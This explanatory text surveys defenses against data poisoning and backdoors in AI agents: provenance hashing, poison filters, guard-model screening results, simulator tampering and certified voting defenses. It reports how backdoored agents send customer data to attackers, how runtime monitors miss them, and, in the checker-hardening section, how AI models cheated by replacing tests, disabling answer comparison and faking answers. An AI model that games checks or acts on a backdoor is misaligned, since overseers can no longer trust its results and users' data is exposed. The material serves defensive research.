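A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed, so an earlier first hash covers more of the data's history. Suppose a worker records traces for Brightwell, the fictional kitchen shop, on Monday. A manager at the supplier edits them on Tuesday, and Brightwell receives them on Wednesday. Brightwell can detect the edit if the recording software hashed the traces on Monday, but not if the first hash dates from Wednesday. Neither hash helps if the worker recorded dishonest traces.

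Developers should also record the provenance of each training record, including who made it, when, with what software and from which websites. Provenance helps a developer who has found one bad record to find the others, although it doesn't identify poison by itself. For example, if an agent leaked data after reading a particular page, every other trace that includes the page is suspect.

### Filters for injected records

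The simplest defence against injection is to limit how much any one source can contribute. In the shop experiment, the backdoor started working somewhere between 80 and 100 poisoned traces. Brightwell could collect its 4,000 traces from 100 workers who contribute 40 each, instead of 20 who contribute 200 each. One dishonest worker would then be well below the threshold, although three who agreed on a trigger would exceed it. The threshold comes from a single experiment, so it is only a rough guide.

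Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical records, so an attacker can't just repeat one text thousands of times. It would probably have removed little of the poison in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, because the researchers had a language model write texts on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles, which allows up to 500,000 combinations.

Outlier filters look for records that are unlike the rest. Many compare the features a model computes for each record, on the assumption that poisoned records will form a separate group. *GradSentry* (2026) notes that this requires enough data and is harder when clean records greatly outnumber poisoned ones. Its own filter for fine-tuning data calculates how each record would change the model's last layer, and treats the record as poisoned if that change is spread unusually evenly over many directions.

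*TraceGuard* (2026) compared several filters on 19 poisoned collections of multimodal data, which combines formats such as pictures and text. Its filter, which uses relationships between records, found at least 90% of the poison in every collection. Three other filters found 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on average. The best of those three also flagged an average of 23% of clean records, while TraceGuard flagged at most 16.2%.

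Even a filter that removes 90% of the poison may leave enough to cause harm. If an attacker places 2,500 poisoned documents in a pretraining set, 250 remain, and that many documents have reliably taught models to produce gibberish. Filtering makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker who expects the filter can place ten times as many documents.

People can also inspect a random sample. If the poisoning rate is p, the chance that a sample of n records contains at least one poisoned record is

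1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, a sample of 119 traces has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned trace. If 250 of 100 million pretraining documents are poisoned, the same chance requires a sample of about 1.2 million. Manual review is therefore practical for traces but not for pretraining data, and it works only if the reviewer recognises the poison.

### Screening the traces in *Malice in Agentland*

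Boisvert and colleagues tested whether four models built to detect harmful content could find the poisoned traces. Some of these traces were poisoned directly, and others came from a teacher agent in a doctored environment. Each cell gives the share of poisoned traces the model detected, followed by its false-alarm rate on clean ones.

| Screening model | Direct poisoning, web | Direct poisoning, shop | Doctored environment, web | Doctored environment, shop |
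|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

AprielGuard's result on the doctored web pages was the only strong one. Those traces included the planted instructions, which are easier to recognise than a harmless-looking trigger. GPT-OSS-Safeguard raised so many false alarms in the shop because it reacted to addresses and credit-card numbers, which are normal in customer service.

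AprielGuard would still have left many poisoned web traces in the data:

1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381

The paper gives 372, which corresponds to a detection rate of 70%. Both counts are above 225, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect in the direct-poisoning test. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the remaining traces would be enough to compromise the agent. That is plausible, but they did not train an agent on the filtered data, and the 225 examples used a different trigger.

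The researchers make the same argument for the shop, where GPT-OSS-Safeguard would miss 158 of 200 poisoned traces. That number may be too high, because they counted a detection only if the model flagged the right step, whereas a developer might discard any trace with a flag. This would remove more of the poisoned traces, but also about half of the clean ones.

A developer could also use AprielGuard as an alarm. It flagged about 861 poisoned web traces and no clean ones. A developer who investigated a few of these would soon have found the planted text and could then have searched the rest for it. An attacker could make that search harder by varying the wording.

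An even simpler check would be to list every outside address that the recorded agents sent data to. In the shop data, the agent sent customer details to the attacker in 200 of the 4,000 traces, which should stand out. This check doesn't require judging whether a text looks harmful, but it would miss an attack that used an approved address.

### Checking a simulator and its outside content

Reviewers of a simulator's code should look for anything that replaces the agent's action, changes what the agent observes or runs only on rare occasions. They could still miss an attack like Daze because it resembles ordinary domain randomisation. Rathbun and colleagues considered two existing defences against backdoors in reinforcement learning, but both need clean experience for comparison, and earlier attacks had already evaded them with less obvious triggers.

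The developer can compare the simulator with a second, independently written one by putting both in the same state, taking the same action many times and counting the outcomes. In the earlier delivery example, the safe route really succeeded 90% of the time, but only 44% of the time in the altered simulator. Twenty trips in each would give about 18 successes in the independent simulator and 9 in the altered one. Smaller changes take more trips to detect, and the developer would need nearly 700 in each simulator to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85%. The test also has to cover the actions that the trained agent avoids.

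Average outcomes can hide a rare event such as Daze's trigger, which appeared in 0.3% of steps in the Atari tests. A developer who can build a trusted copy of the same simulator can test more strictly by giving both copies the same random numbers and actions, then comparing the resulting states one by one. At a rate of 0.3%, a run of 1,000 steps has a 95% chance of including the trigger. This test doesn't work with an independently written simulator, because its states never match exactly. An attacker could also write code that stays inactive during short tests.

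Developers also need to control outside content in environments for language-model agents. They can copy the web pages and tool replies before training, check the copies and block live internet access. One useful check is to compare the text a page gives the agent with what a human visitor would see. The web attack in *Malice in Agentland* hid its instructions in text that the agent received but a human visitor would not see.

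### Hardening a checker

A reinforcement-learning environment is only as reliable as its checker. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first asked three AI models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the checkers' code. On 409 of the tasks (22%), the models found ways to get full marks without doing the work.

The researchers then developed an automatic method for repairing such checkers:

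1. Move the checker to a separate workspace and copy only the files it needs to score, so that the agent can't edit the tests.
2. Let a "hacker" model read the checker's code and try to earn full marks without completing the task.
3. Give any successful attack to a "fixer" model, which repairs the checker or changes which files it receives.
4. Accept the repair only if it keeps the task's requirements, known good solutions still pass, and another model can still solve the task without seeing the checker.
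5. Attack the repaired checker again, and stop when the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

The repeated attacks matter because one repair often leaves another way to cheat. In one programming task, the hacker model replaced the real tests with its own. After a repair, it disabled the function that compared answers, and after further repairs it made up answers to the test cases.

A cheap model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did this work on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line problems. The table shows the percentage of single attempts in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, then solved the task honestly or cheated successfully.

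| Version of the checker | Honest success | Cheating without help | Cheating with known exploits as hints | Cheating with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Fully hardened | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Hardening worked well against agents that could not see the code, but an agent that could read it still cheated successfully in most attempts. When the researchers left out step 4, that agent's rate of successful cheating fell further, to 57.5%, but honest success fell to 71.2% because the fixer had blocked legitimate solutions along with the flaws. The full method can also lower honest success. On SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

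Zeng and colleagues designed the method to stop the trained model from exploiting a checker, not to catch a supplier who has sabotaged one. It may find a planted flaw that gives marks for unfinished work, since the hacker searches for such flaws, but it would not find a checker that gives extra marks for a harmful action during properly completed work. The method also relies on a reference solution, which often comes with the task. If a dishonest supplier wrote a solution that used the planted flaw, step 4 would reject any repair that removed the flaw. The researchers leave using the method during reinforcement learning to future work.

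### Restricting what a poisoned model can do

Since every check can miss something, developers should also limit what a poisoned model can do. For example, a customer-service agent rarely needs to send data to arbitrary addresses. If software outside the model blocks all but a few approved ones, the model's attempts to send data to an attacker's server will fail. Boisvert and colleagues note that an attacker could instead choose an action that the restrictions allow, such as deleting data or sending private information through an approved email tool.

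The researchers also tested two models that screened each observation and action while the finished agent worked. In the shop, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time with either one. On the web, it succeeded 91.7% of the time without screening, 84.6% with LlamaFirewall and 92.7% with Granite Guardian. They argue that effective monitoring has to consider the whole conversation and the user's goal. For example, sending a customer's address to a courier is normal after an order, but not after a question about opening hours.

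### Guarantees from separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method that, unlike filters and monitors, offers a guarantee against attacks nobody has tried before, provided the attacker changes only a limited number of records. The developer splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote.

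A rule based only on a record's contents decides which model the record goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by the number of models and used the remainder. With 50 models, an image whose pixels sum to 48,213 goes to model 13. Adding or deleting other records can't change which model it goes to. Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same records always produce the same model.

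An added or deleted record therefore affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which closes the gap by two. The number of additions and deletions that cannot change the answer is at least

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

This formula applies if the winner also wins ties. Otherwise, the developer subtracts 1 from the gap before dividing.

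Suppose 150 models vote "stop sign" and 90 vote "speed limit". If 30 models switch, the vote is 120 to 120, and "stop sign" still wins if ties favour it. So the answer is safe against up to 30 added or deleted records, or 29 if ties favour "speed limit".

Replacing a record counts as one deletion and one addition, and may affect two models, so the answer is safe against only 15 replacements. The same is true of label flips if the rule for assigning records uses the label. If the rule ignores labels, a flipped record stays with the same model, and the answer is safe against 30 flips. Levine and Feizi's version for label flips lets every model learn general features from all the images, while using only its own share of the labels. This makes the models more accurate, but it requires the images to be trustworthy.

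The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool a model trained on clean data.

### What the guarantee costs

Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on all of it. In the table, "changes tolerated" is the largest number of changes for which half of the test images were both correctly classified and guaranteed safe. The training times are totals for one graphics processor, but a developer can train the models in parallel.

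| Data and type of attack | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, additions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits, additions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
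| German road signs, additions and deletions | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 50 | 90.9% | 25 | 0.8 hours, plus learning the shared features |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours, plus learning the shared features |

Using more models can increase the number of changes the system is guaranteed to tolerate, but only if each model still has enough data to learn the task. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models left each with about 200 images and reduced both accuracy and the number of changes tolerated. The finished system is also slower, because every model processes each new input.

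A limit of nine changes out of 50,000 images covers only four replaced images, whereas the gradient-matching attacks on CIFAR-10 altered 500. An attack that exceeds the limit may still fail, but the guarantee no longer applies.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean records to learn, the number of poisoned records that a data set of N records can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n. If so, and if each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and there may be little room for further improvement.

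The method is a poor fit for large language models. With k models, the guarantee covers at most k/2 changes, even if the vote is unanimous. Protection against 250 injected documents would therefore take at least 500 models. If a developer split Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens among them, each model would get about 12 billion. The developer would also need a way to combine 500 different pieces of writing into one answer.

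### Voting on an agent's next action

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to agents that learn from stored experience. It assigned each recorded episode to one of up to 100 groups, trained a policy on each group and let the policies vote on every action. In the table, "changes tolerated" is the number of episodes that could be added or deleted without changing the chosen action, averaged over the steps of a run. As before, a replaced episode counts as two changes.

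| Environment | Changes tolerated with 50 policies | Reward with 50 policies | Reward with one ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, a road-crossing game | 16.8 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 60.3 | 97.6 |
| Highway, a driving simulation | 7.2 | 29.1 | 28.9 |

Breakout rewards varied so much between runs that the size of the loss there is uncertain. The guarantee was strongest in Freeway, where most policies agree because moving forward is usually right. In Breakout, the right action changes constantly, and a single mistake as the ball nears the paddle can make the player miss the ball.

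So Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes from the last few steps. This helped in Freeway but often made things worse in the other two environments. One version took 79 seconds to play a run of Freeway, compared with 2.5 seconds for an ordinary policy.

The Freeway data set held 121,892 episodes. Even at the safest step, the number of changes tolerated was only about 0.02% of that total. For Breakout, it was about 0.01% of 209,049 episodes.

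Guaranteeing each action does little to guarantee the total reward, because changing one action can lead the agent to states it would not otherwise have visited. Wu and colleagues calculated a separate lower limit on the total. For a given number of poisoned episodes, their program finds every action that an attacker could force at each step, follows all the resulting paths and reports the lowest reward. This works only if each action has a single possible result, and the number of paths grows so quickly that they tested only the first 75 steps of Breakout.

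### When the experience itself is false

An agent that is still collecting experience can be easier to protect than one that learns only from a stored data set. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Zhang and colleagues that learning robustly from stored data is strictly harder than learning online. The proof covers linear Markov decision processes, a simplified class in which rewards and transitions follow linear formulas.

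The delivery example shows one advantage of fresh experience. If an attacker can falsify the results of at most 50 trips, they can shift the measured success rate by at most 5 percentage points after 1,000 trips, and by at most 0.5 points after 10,000. An agent with a fixed log of 1,000 trips can't reduce the error by collecting more.

Wu and colleagues also describe a defence against false rewards by Banihashem and colleagues (2021). It assumes that the attacker made the smallest change that would teach the target policy, as in the attacks by Ma and colleagues and by Rakhsha and colleagues. The defender works out which true rewards could have led to the observed ones, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result. An attacker can break this assumption by making a larger change.

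All these methods need some limit on what the attacker has changed. An altered simulator can falsify every trip, so more trips only narrow the agent's estimate around the wrong success rate. Voting doesn't help either. If a developer divides the log from such a simulator among 50 policies, the safe route will succeed about 44% of the time in each policy's share, and every policy will learn to take the risky one. The vote will be 50 to 0, and by the formula, 25 added or deleted episodes could not change the result. That is correct, but the result is still wrong because the developer never had a clean data set.

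Voting among policies could help if each was trained in a different simulator. If policies from five independently written simulators all agree, an attacker who later corrupted any two simulators could not change the result, because the other three policies would still form a majority. This protection disappears if all five simulators rely on the same physics software and the attacker has altered it.
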